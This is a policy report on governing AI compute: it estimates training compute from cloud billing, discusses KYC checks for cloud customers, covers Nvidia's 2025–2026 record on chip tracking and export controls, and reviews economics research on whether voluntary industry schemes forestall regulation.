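20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is about six times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but 62% of the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US executive order. Billing records contain the number of chips, their type and the rental period, but not utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. The estimate is proportional to utilisation.

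| Utilisation | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 30% | 4.7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 70% | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

An invoice is nearly enough to show that the customer passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because any utilisation above about 6% would exceed it. An invoice can't show whether the customer passed the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would have required an average utilisation above 64%. That is high (Heim and colleagues assume 34% in an example of their own). A provider could probably rule it out by measuring chip activity, but not from billing records alone.

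The other inputs can be wrong too. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26, and 38,000 would be enough. The correct speed also depends on the number format, because an H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the customer in the earlier example had trained in 8-bit at the same utilisation, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^26, above both thresholds.

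The thresholds apply to a single model, but an invoice covers everything the customer did, so the total is an upper limit on the size of any one training run with that provider. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training itself, because developers also run experiments. If the 6.2 × 10^25 was the customer's whole budget, the model might account for only 1.6 to 3.1 × 10^25 of it. The total is a good way to decide which customers to question, but it doesn't prove that any of them crossed a threshold.

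Heim and colleagues recommend that providers also record the rate at which a customer can compute. The US order used such a rate in a separate rule, which required owners to report any cluster that could exceed 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough networking. Reaching that rate would take 100,000 H100s at the speed assumed here. The customer's 20,000-chip cluster would have been far too small to report, although it could train a model well above the EU threshold in three months.

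### KYC checks for the largest customers

Usage records are of limited value if the name on the account belongs to a shell company. Egan and Heim propose KYC checks like those at banks, but only for customers whose total compute passes a threshold. They would start it at about the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and review it regularly. The process would go roughly as follows:

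1. The provider identifies orders large enough to reach the threshold. These cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team, so it knows about them in advance.
2. The customer supplies its registration documents and names its directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it.
3. The provider checks these details against government registries and sanctions lists. It also checks the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.
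4. The customer explains in general terms what the compute is for, and whether it will sublet any of it.
5. The provider keeps a running total of chip-hours for customers whose needs are uncertain, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
6. A customer who reaches the threshold without having completed the checks loses access.

Under the proposal, providers would also report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs include unclear funding, close ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models normally need.

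The running total also depends on the utilisation the provider assumes. With a threshold of 10^26, the customer in the example would trigger the 50% warning on day 73 if the provider assumed 40% utilisation, and would never trigger the 80% warning. If the provider cautiously counted every chip-hour at full speed, the warnings would come on days 29 and 47, and the total would reach the threshold on day 58. A scheme would have to specify the method, or two providers could treat identical customers differently.

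Few customers would be involved. Egan and Heim expected most to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, and only a handful of models were large enough to reach it when they wrote. They cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, but banks have to screen millions of ordinary customers. With so few to check, a cloud company could investigate each one much more thoroughly, for example by commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. It might need to, because a determined buyer can hide behind nominee directors, and AI tools can now produce convincing fake identity documents. Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced KYC as only moderately effective. They recommend it for screening buyers before a sale, but not for monitoring them afterwards.

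There is little public evidence of what providers do. The large and small firms in the 2024 study collected names, payment details and some government-issued identification, and had well-defined policies for storing this information. Egan and Heim could say only that sales teams might already do something like KYC on large orders to make sure they get paid. A credit check can show whether a customer is able to pay, but not necessarily who controls the customer or how it will use the chips. Microsoft publicly called for KYC in 2023. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but screening remained largely a matter of company policy.

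A cloud provider that knows who its customer is won't necessarily turn it away, as Southeast Asia shows. BIS had long advised that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres in the region grew to serve Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips but, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), could apparently rent them. Many operators presumably knew where their customers were based, but they had no clear legal reason to refuse the business until the remote-access rule of November 2026, in which BIS claimed that such rentals had been illegal since 2023.

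Shortly before that rule came out, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. To comply, an operator has to find out where its customers are headquartered, so the demand amounts to a basic KYC requirement from a supplier. The limit is generous, though. If "business" means chips, a data centre with 20,000 H100s could still rent 9,800 of them to Chinese companies. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, three times the EU threshold.

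### What stops a provider from acting alone

Cloud companies sell confidentiality as part of their service. Their contracts generally say that they will not look at a customer's data without permission unless they need to keep the service running or the law compels them. Some also offer confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps code and data unreadable even to the owner of the machine. These protections largely prevent providers from inspecting what a customer is training. Providers are freer to record and report chip-hours, power use and network traffic, provided that their terms of service explain how they will use such data. They could add a reporting clause to new contracts fairly easily, but they would have to renegotiate existing ones.

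Confidential computing might eventually make some of this unnecessary. A chip could sign a statement that a training run had stayed below a certain size, or had not used a particular data set, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) still says that monitoring confidential workloads might have to wait for them.

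Privacy rules don't seem to rule out KYC for cloud providers if it covers only the biggest corporate customers, although the same paper cites a 2024 assessment by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible with those rules. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, protects individuals, and places far fewer limits on a record that a company rented 20,000 chips. But KYC files would also contain directors' birth dates and home addresses, which are personal data. The GDPR allows a company to process these when EU or national law requires it. A company that collects them voluntarily needs another justification, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the director's privacy. Sending the files to the United States adds legal risk, since the EU's highest court has struck down two successive agreements on transatlantic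 data transfers.

US communications law could be a bigger obstacle to voluntary reporting. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which probably includes firms that rent out GPUs. It generally bars them from volunteering a customer's records to the government, even if the records contain none of the customer's data. The main exceptions are the customer's consent, a legal order and an emergency that threatens someone's life. The Act places far fewer limits on giving such records to private parties, so an American neocloud might find it easier to tell Nvidia who rents its chips than to tell BIS. A consent clause in the contract would probably solve this, but the customers that most interest BIS are the least likely to sign one.

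A reporting law would therefore allow providers to report as well as require them to. Because the records already exist, providers might need little time to build what they need to comply, so early cooperation would save less time here than it would for location checks. Providers could prepare more usefully by agreeing on consent clauses and a common way to count compute.

Even with a law, companies may resist government demands. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, describe the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help it get into a terrorism suspect's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could decide whether the government can compel a company to give such help. A count of chip-hours is much less intrusive than the contents of a phone, but customers might still suspect that a cloud company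 that volunteered it would volunteer more data.

Providers would need to share information about their customers to spot one who divides a project among several clouds, but competition law makes this risky. Knowing who a rival's largest customers are, and how much they buy, could help companies fix prices or divide up the market. Egan and Heim find some reassurance in a joint statement by the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a list of threats is much less commercially sensitive than a list of customers, and they recommend that the authorities publish guidance for compute providers. A technique called private set intersection would reduce the risk by letting two companies find the names that appear on both of their lists without revealing any of the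 others.

A customer who dislikes the checks can also go elsewhere. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 providers of GPU clouds, so someone who wants a few hundred chips has many options. Far fewer providers could supply 20,000 H100s in one well-connected cluster, and if those few had similar rules, a large customer would find it hard to avoid the checks. But each provider has a strong incentive to have looser rules than the others. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, renting out 20,000 chips for 90 days would bring in about $86 million. A provider that turned the customer away would lose that revenue, and the training run would still go ahead if a competitor took the order.

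These checks give little assurance about a developer that owns its data centres. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI, and several of the biggest buyers, including Google and Meta, also train leading models. Google has excellent records of its own compute use, but outsiders would have to trust Google to report them accurately. The problem extends to close partners, since Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, has a financial interest in its progress. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and, for developers that run their own data centres, direct inspections by a regulator.

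## What have chip makers and AI companies done before they had to?

Nvidia had software that could identify the country its chips were in for about a year before it required any customer to use it. A lack of technology can't explain that delay, so the company's record from 2025 to December 2026 is mainly evidence about incentives. AI developers have also acted before the law required it, mostly by making public pledges about their models. Their record gives some evidence of how well companies keep promises that nobody can enforce.

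### Nvidia's case against tracking

In early 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters he was preparing a bill on chip tracking. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them, according to TechRider.ro, a Romanian site that retold the Reuters story. Foster thought much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

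Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Two days later Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that AI chips had been diverted. In July the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which lobbies for American chip companies, and TechNet, a technology lobby group, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated, Transformer reports. Also in July, the White House, in its AI Action Plan, called on the government to explore location verification.

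In an August 2025 Nvidia blog post, the company's chief security officer argued that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers would find and use them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* quotes him comparing chips with such features to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

The post mostly attacked something the bill did not require, but Nvidia had some reason to worry about what might come next. Foster's original plan would also have stopped chips from starting up without proper authorisation. He now says he will propose a stricter law next year, requiring every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. The post did accept one milder kind of tracking, phone-finding features, because they are optional software under the user's control. Nvidia described its own tool in similar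 terms four months later.

Nvidia's private statements are harder to establish. Former congressional staffers told Semafor that in 2025 the company called the bill's location requirement impossible to meet. They recalled Nvidia saying that tracking would take entirely new technology and would still be easy to fool, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which summarises Semafor's November 2026 report. Its lobbyists also warned of new cyber vulnerabilities. One former staffer said that a committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices. Another accused the company of lying to Congress.

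Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review that in technical discussions Nvidia's representatives readily agreed that the company could comply with the bill's anti-smuggling measures. Infobae's Spanish retelling of the interview adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia neither confirmed the account nor responded to requests for comment. Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia didn't adopt tracking voluntarily if it was feasible.

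Both accounts come from people who worked on the bill or sponsored it, and the staffers are anonymous. Both could be right if Foster heard from engineers and the others heard from lobbyists. The claim that tracking needed entirely new technology looks wrong in hindsight, since Nvidia was demonstrating a location feature within months. Its warning about spoofing was more reasonable, because even supporters of location checks accept that a sophisticated adversary could manipulate the checks. A company could also sincerely doubt that it could meet an unwritten federal standard by a fixed deadline, even while building a less demanding feature for its customers.

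### An optional tool, and a condition that Nvidia resisted

On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had shut down the alleged $160 million smuggling network. The same day, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). Within about two days, Reuters revealed the location software. Nvidia confirmed that the software could show which country a chip was in but, according to Infobae, did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

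The H200 sales gave Nvidia an early chance to accept monitoring in return for a licence. US officials wanted sellers to identify their cloud customers before shipping any chips, and to vet every buyer of more than a few thousand chips. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, called the cloud-customer requirement a deal-killer in January 2026. The company also pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. In early February, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Nvidia still had not accepted the know-your-customer condition as drafted.

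Nvidia also passed the proposed conditions to its prospective customers. According to a House committee's summary of Teter's later testimony, Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese firms supplied edits, and Teter presented their position to US agencies. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that it was unclear whether the Commerce Department used any of the edits. The department replied, in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants and that the final conditions were "lengthy and robust".

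It is normal for a company to negotiate licence terms, but the episode is more informative about Nvidia's willingness to cooperate than the launch of a free tool, because here monitoring might have reduced its sales. Teter later told lawmakers that he knew of no checks by Nvidia on H200s after they reached China, according to a statement by Representative Gregory Meeks in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*.

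### The industry association's opposition

In March 2026 the SIA again opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Three months earlier Nvidia, an SIA member, had confirmed that it had built location software. "Untested" was still partly fair, since Nvidia did not generally release the software until May and nobody had tried it as an anti-smuggling control. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend. Infobae reports that the bill would accept site inspections or sworn company statements instead of a signal from the chip, and companies could already do both.

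The SIA's position may not have been shared across the industry. A former SIA official told CBS News that Teter, a longtime board member, came to dominate the association, and that people grew frustrated because the association merely echoed Nvidia. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, the association spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, the most in its history. Nvidia's own lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, while its lobbyists increased from 4 to 34. One former official's complaint is weak evidence of what other members thought, but Nvidia had the money and the motive to lead.

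On the other side, six firms that specialise in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology wrote in support of the bill, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They argued that it would make American chip companies more competitive. They might also expect a tracking law to bring them customers, so neither side's lobbying is good evidence of whether tracking is feasible.

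### What voluntary cooperation did in the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the US has been investigating since 2024 for suspected diversion, was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. It denies wrongdoing. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Yet Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors that November, worth about $787 million. If both Nvidia's statement and the records are right, somebody else supplied the chips. A supplier that stops selling to a customer can't prevent its other buyers from supplying that customer unless it can see where the chips go next.

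Nvidia also offered information to investigators. In the late summer of 2025, Teter contacted the Commerce Department agents who were building the case, with permission from the official in charge of export controls. Nvidia says it wanted to provide information and help stop illegal shipments, but some Justice Department officials worried that the official's contact with Nvidia had tainted the investigation. Bloomberg reported that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the government were about 50,000 chips below the true number.

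It is still unclear why the figure was too low, and a large company can make an honest mistake about sales that pass through several resellers. But a regulator that relied on the total would have been badly misled, because its account of a single customer would have been missing half as many GPUs as there are in Nvidia's whole tracking scheme.

But better tracking might not have led to quicker action. A former State Department official told Semafor that officials were already considering whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List in the spring of 2025. Commerce added it about a year and a half later, on 23 November 2026, and did not need a location signal from every chip to do so. According to a former Commerce official, adding a company to the list can take very little time if the department is determined to do it.

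### November 2026

By early October 2026, Nvidia had stopped saying there was no evidence of diversion. It told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the media had found only an insignificant amount compared with the computing capacity China already had. On 29 October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, an allegation Beijing denies. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also records the Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres.

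Nvidia had already made its own demand of overseas clouds by then. On 7 November, more than a week before the rule, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) described Nvidia's reported 51% rule, which in effect makes those clouds find out which customers are Chinese. Ten months earlier, Nvidia had called a requirement to identify cloud customers a deal-killer, although that requirement applied to its H200 sales to China.

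The larger announcement came on 30 November, the day before Huang was due to answer questions from three House committees. Nvidia said that it would:

- require neoclouds outside the US to run Fleet Intelligence, so that Commerce Department inspectors could check which chips they had and where
- visit customers after delivery to make sure that chips were still at their authorised sites
- appoint a chief compliance officer and a vice president for national security risks
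- support legislation giving Commerce explicit authority over remote access to chips

Nvidia said its expanded chip export controls and tracking are designed to "combat smuggling and diversion", according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Standard called Nvidia's new openness to export limits a notable shift for a company that had long resisted them.

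Servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips had reportedly turned up in Shanghai, and on the day of the announcement the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* also cites TechCrunch's warning that Fleet Intelligence doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself.

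Nvidia also weakened one of its promises within a week. When it announced Huang's return, it said that the new compliance officer would report to a board committee. By 30 November, the officer was to report to both Huang and the board, a minor change that no law prevented.

Lawmakers questioned Huang and Teter that week and were unimpressed. Meeks said each man had pointed elsewhere when asked who was in charge of export compliance. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia had probably had the controls of "a video game chip-making company". In testimony Nvidia released before his Senate hearing, Huang said it had a team dedicated to keeping its technology away from bad actors, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). At the hearing, he acknowledged that he and the company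 needed to take security concerns more seriously, as The American Conservative's *Trump’s Big Bet on Jensen Huang* reports.

### What moved Nvidia?

Customer demand explains the optional tool well, because the tool helps operators maintain their machines and they had widely installed it before Nvidia required anything. Demand explains the location feature less well, because most operators already know which country their machines are in. It hardly explains the requirement, because Nvidia would not need to compel neoclouds to install something they all wanted.

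The other candidates are forms of outside pressure, most of which have dates. The table shows the number of days from each date to the requirement of 30 November 2026.

| Pressure | Date | Days until Nvidia required the tool |
|---|---|---|
| House members introduce the Chip Security Act | 15 May 2025 | 564 |
| Prosecutors announce arrests over exports through Malaysia and Thailand | 20 November 2025 | 375 |
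| Prosecutors charge three people linked to Super Micro | 19 March 2026 | 256 |
| The press report that led to the congressional inquiry | 29 October 2026 | 32 |
| Democrats win both houses of Congress | 3 November 2026 | 27 |
| Commerce issues its rule on foreign data centres | 16 November 2026 | 14 |

The prosecutions were serious. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited about $510 million in diverted servers in the Super Micro case alone, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She and Republican Senator Jim Banks had already asked the Commerce Department to consider pausing Nvidia's export licences for China and Southeast Asia. Nvidia responded that strict compliance was a top priority and that existing enforcement mechanisms were rigorous and effective, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Nvidia left tracking optional for another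 eight months. Prosecuting middlemen was therefore not enough to produce a requirement, though it may have made one easier to justify later.

The pending bill wasn't enough either, at least while it looked unlikely to pass. It might explain why Nvidia added a location feature to maintenance software, since the company was privately demonstrating the feature in the months after lawmakers introduced the bill. But the bill had been before Congress for a year and a half when the requirement came. In August 2026 the White House still opposed the bill, according to Semafor.

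That leaves the events of November. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) describes Nvidia's moves as a response to lawmakers' scrutiny, which fits the timing well. But the inquiry also made the bill more likely to pass. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both came to support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Business advisers quoted in Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington’s China Hawks* said many companies were paying more attention to threats from the incoming Democratic Congress. Nvidia could have been trying to calm the committees, to soften a law it now expected, or both.

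The Commerce rule may also have made tracking commercially useful. After it came out, at least two companies that build servers with Nvidia chips suspended shipments to Southeast Asia, according to a Nikkei Asia report retold in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia’s Supply Chain Turmoil Worsens As Several Partners Begin Halting Southeast Asia* (2026). One held back servers that its own executive considered legal. An executive at a supplier expected to need more information from clients before applying for licences, and feared being left with expensive unsold boards. In these conditions, it is easier to sell to a neocloud that can prove where its chips are, so the requirement could have helped Nvidia's sales.

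The order of events shows that Nvidia was not waiting for the technology, and that neither the bill's introduction nor the smuggling cases prompted a requirement within months. The inquiry, the election, the revived bill and the rule all fell within about a month, so the dates can't separate their effects. The dates also can't show what Nvidia would have done if Congress had never shown an interest. AMD would be a useful comparison, because it also sells AI chips and faced the same bill and rule, but was not at the centre of the inquiry. If AMD had imposed a similar requirement at the same time, the inquiry would look less important.

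### Other chip and cloud companies

AMD and Intel also belong to the SIA, so the group's opposition to the bill is some evidence that they opposed it too, though weak evidence if the former official is right about Nvidia's influence. AMD also had a stake in the Chinese market. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia's new requirement doesn't cover AMD's chips, and a neocloud that dislikes Fleet Intelligence could try buying from AMD instead.

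Google went further than Nvidia, and earlier, but only inside its own data centres. Two people with direct knowledge of its operations told Reuters in 2025 that the company already tracked the location of its own AI chips, and of others in its network, for security. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. This is evidence that a very large operator can track its chips and finds it worthwhile. But Google was tracking machines in its own network, so it had no customers to persuade, and it benefits directly from finding a missing one. Nvidia would have to impose tracking on its customers, mainly for the benefit of the US government.

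Nvidia's requirement does not cover the large American clouds, though Microsoft called for KYC checks well before the export rules reached cloud rentals. Server makers such as Gigabyte and Super Micro are in a worse position than the clouds or Nvidia, because they ship complete machines to resellers and may learn from the press where those machines ended up. The server makers that stopped shipping to Southeast Asia in November were not explicitly banned from filling those orders, but they stopped only after a new rule had made the sales legally risky.

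### Pledges about AI models

AI developers started making formal promises to the US government in July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more companies, including Nvidia, joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publish reports on what their models can do. The White House set no penalties for breaking these promises.

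In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and applied it to the 16 companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

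These scores measure disclosure, so a company that did everything it promised and published nothing would get zero. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a firm has good reasons not to describe its defences in detail. An outsider can't tell whether the low score reflects poor security or secrecy. A chip-tracking scheme would have the same problem if companies reported only that they were taking part. It could avoid this by giving inspectors signed location records, which they can check without publishing anything.

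Companies also revise their pledges when keeping them becomes a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had promised to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, so that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let less careful ones overtake it. A chip maker whose rival sells untracked chips could make the same argument, as could a cloud provider that loses a large customer by asking who owns that customer.

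On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed another voluntary accord, this time on the safety of advanced AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its own models, bring in outside auditors and make an independent committee of its board responsible for safety. The government can still prosecute violations of existing law, but courts cannot enforce the accord itself. Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that binding rules on American laboratories would not restrain the developers of Chinese models that anyone can download, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *بعد عودة هوانغ إلى «إنفيديا»... من يقود سباق أميركا مع الصين؟*.

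The accord leaves much of the oversight to company boards, but within eight weeks one signatory's board faced a difficult security decision and relied on the government's judgment. Nvidia's directors said on 17 November that they did not intend to bring Huang back. By the 23rd, after pressure from the president and vice president, they had voted unanimously to bring him back, though their own investigation was unfinished. They said they were confident that his return posed no security risk because of assurances from senior government officials. Those officials may well have had intelligence that the directors couldn't see. Warren has asked which officials gave the assurances.

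## Do voluntary schemes bring laws forward or hold them back?

Nvidia's record doesn't show whether the company was preparing for a tracking law or trying to avoid one. Economists have studied the same question since the 1990s, mostly by looking at firms that cut pollution before any law required it. Their models show why a firm might act early for either reason. Their data usually show whether a voluntary programme reduced pollution, and only rarely when a law arrived, so most of the evidence on timing is indirect.

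### Two motives for the same decision

Suppose a monitoring law would cost a chip company $20 million and has a 50% chance of passing. If the company does nothing, its expected cost is $10 million. It could instead run a voluntary scheme for $2 million. If the scheme persuades some legislators that the problem is under control, the chance of a law might fall to 30%, which would reduce the company's total expected cost to $8 million, including the scheme. The company would therefore run the scheme to make the law less likely.

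Now suppose that the scheme doesn't affect legislators but teaches the company how to comply, so that the law would cost it only 14. The expected cost is 2 + 7 = 9, still less than 10, so the company acts again, this time to prepare for the law.

| What the company does | Cost of scheme | Chance of law | Cost of law | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| Forestalls | 2 | 30% | 20 | 8 |
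| Prepares | 2 | 50% | 14 | 9 |
| Both | 2 | 30% | 14 | 6.2 |

The companies in the last three rows would look the same to an outsider, since each spends 2 on monitoring and talks about responsibility, but enforcement would start at quite different times. Suppose the law has the same chance of passing in each two-year Congress. At 50%, it takes four years on average to pass, and at 30% it takes about 6.7. If preparation saves a year of building after the law passes, a company that only prepares brings enforcement forward by a year. A company that only forestalls the law delays enforcement by 2.7 years, and one that does both delays it by 1.7. Doing both also costs the company least, which is a problem for supporters of early cooperation.

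The motives do lead to different behavior when the chance of a law changes. If a law becomes certain whatever the company does, forestalling is worth nothing, while preparation is worth 6. A company that speeds up its monitoring work after a bill passes was probably preparing, at least in part, and one that loses interest probably wasn't. Publicity is another clue, because legislators must know about a scheme to be reassured by it, whereas engineers can prepare in private.

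A company that has prepared may even start to want the law. If compliance now costs it 14 and still costs its rival 20, a mandate puts the rival at a disadvantage. Delmas and Terlaak, in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, include this among firms' reasons for making such agreements with regulators, since firms can develop new skills ahead of competitors. Firms can also reduce their regulatory burden and advertise their good behaviour to customers, according to the paper.

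### How a modest scheme can stop a stricter law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat a campaign for regulation like a new competitor entering a market. Citizens campaign only if a law would improve on what they already have by more than the campaign costs. Suppose the law would be worth 10 to them and the campaign would cost 4. With no voluntary scheme, they gain 6 by campaigning. If companies adopt a scheme worth 7 to citizens, the law would add only 3, less than the cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns. Any scheme worth more than 6 would have prevented the campaign, so the companies didn't need to match the law.

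Citizens gain from this, ending up with 7 instead of 6, and the companies avoid a stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues derive the conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included. So forestalling a law isn't necessarily bad for the public, although it means enforcement comes later or never.

The good result depends on citizens knowing what the scheme is worth. If they think it is worth 7 when it is worth 2, they give up a gain of 6 for one of 2. People can smell some kinds of pollution, but almost nobody outside Nvidia and its customers can judge how well a chip-tracking scheme works.

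Maxwell and colleagues also tested part of the theory using data on toxic chemical releases. They used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut releases when the threat increased. This is decent evidence that firms respond to political pressure, but it doesn't show that the cuts prevented any laws. A company in a place with many conservationists might also clean up to please its customers or staff.

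Governments can negotiate with companies as well as threaten them. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) model agreements that firms accept because legislation is possible. Their journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), examines whether such agreements help or harm the environment. A simplified model for chips shows why this question is hard to answer.

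Suppose a law would require companies to track all of their exported chips, at a cost of 20, or 0.2 for each percentage point of coverage. Under a voluntary agreement, companies can choose their own methods and pay only 0.15 per point. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, a regulator who waits for it can expect 50% coverage, and the companies can expect to pay 10. The companies would therefore accept an agreement with up to 67% coverage, which also costs 10. Both sides prefer any deal between 50% and 67% to waiting, and where they settle in that range depends on their bargaining power.

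If the chance of a law is only 10%, the same calculation gives a range of 10% to 13%, so a less likely law leads to a weaker agreement. Even at 50%, the best deal covers a third fewer chips than the law would have. The assumption that agreements are cheaper may also be wrong. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, found no theoretical grounds for ruling out agreements that raise firms' costs and leave society worse off.

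The most direct theoretical result about timing, from Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), is that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. The paper models a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator who can step in at any point. Without a regulator, the firm regulates itself to prevent or end a boycott. With one, the firm does so to preempt public regulation, and the activists boycott it to make public regulation more likely. The delays make sense because a regulator has a reason to wait if the firm might regulate itself.

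Something like this seems to have happened with carbon taxes. In their study of voluntary agreements, the economists Böhringer and Rutherford write that campaigns for such agreements led several rich countries to suspend plans for these taxes. But they add that governments were increasingly reluctant to impose them anyway, because they feared losing production and jobs. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, puts more weight on this explanation. In his model, a government may offer a weak voluntary programme because political opposition has already made a tax impossible, in which case the programme is not what prevented the tax.

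We would expect to see countries with voluntary schemes and no laws if voluntary schemes block laws, but also if governments turn to voluntary schemes when laws are already blocked. This makes it hard to tell from history whether the schemes block laws.

### Experiments on public and political support

An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who hears about a voluntary scheme. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether news of companies' voluntary environmental programmes changed demand for regulation among voters, environmental activists and government officials. They reached the activists through Audubon, an American conservation group. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports that the experiments covered six environmental issues, and describes them as a notable exception in a field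 where researchers had generally not asked whether private schemes change what voters want.

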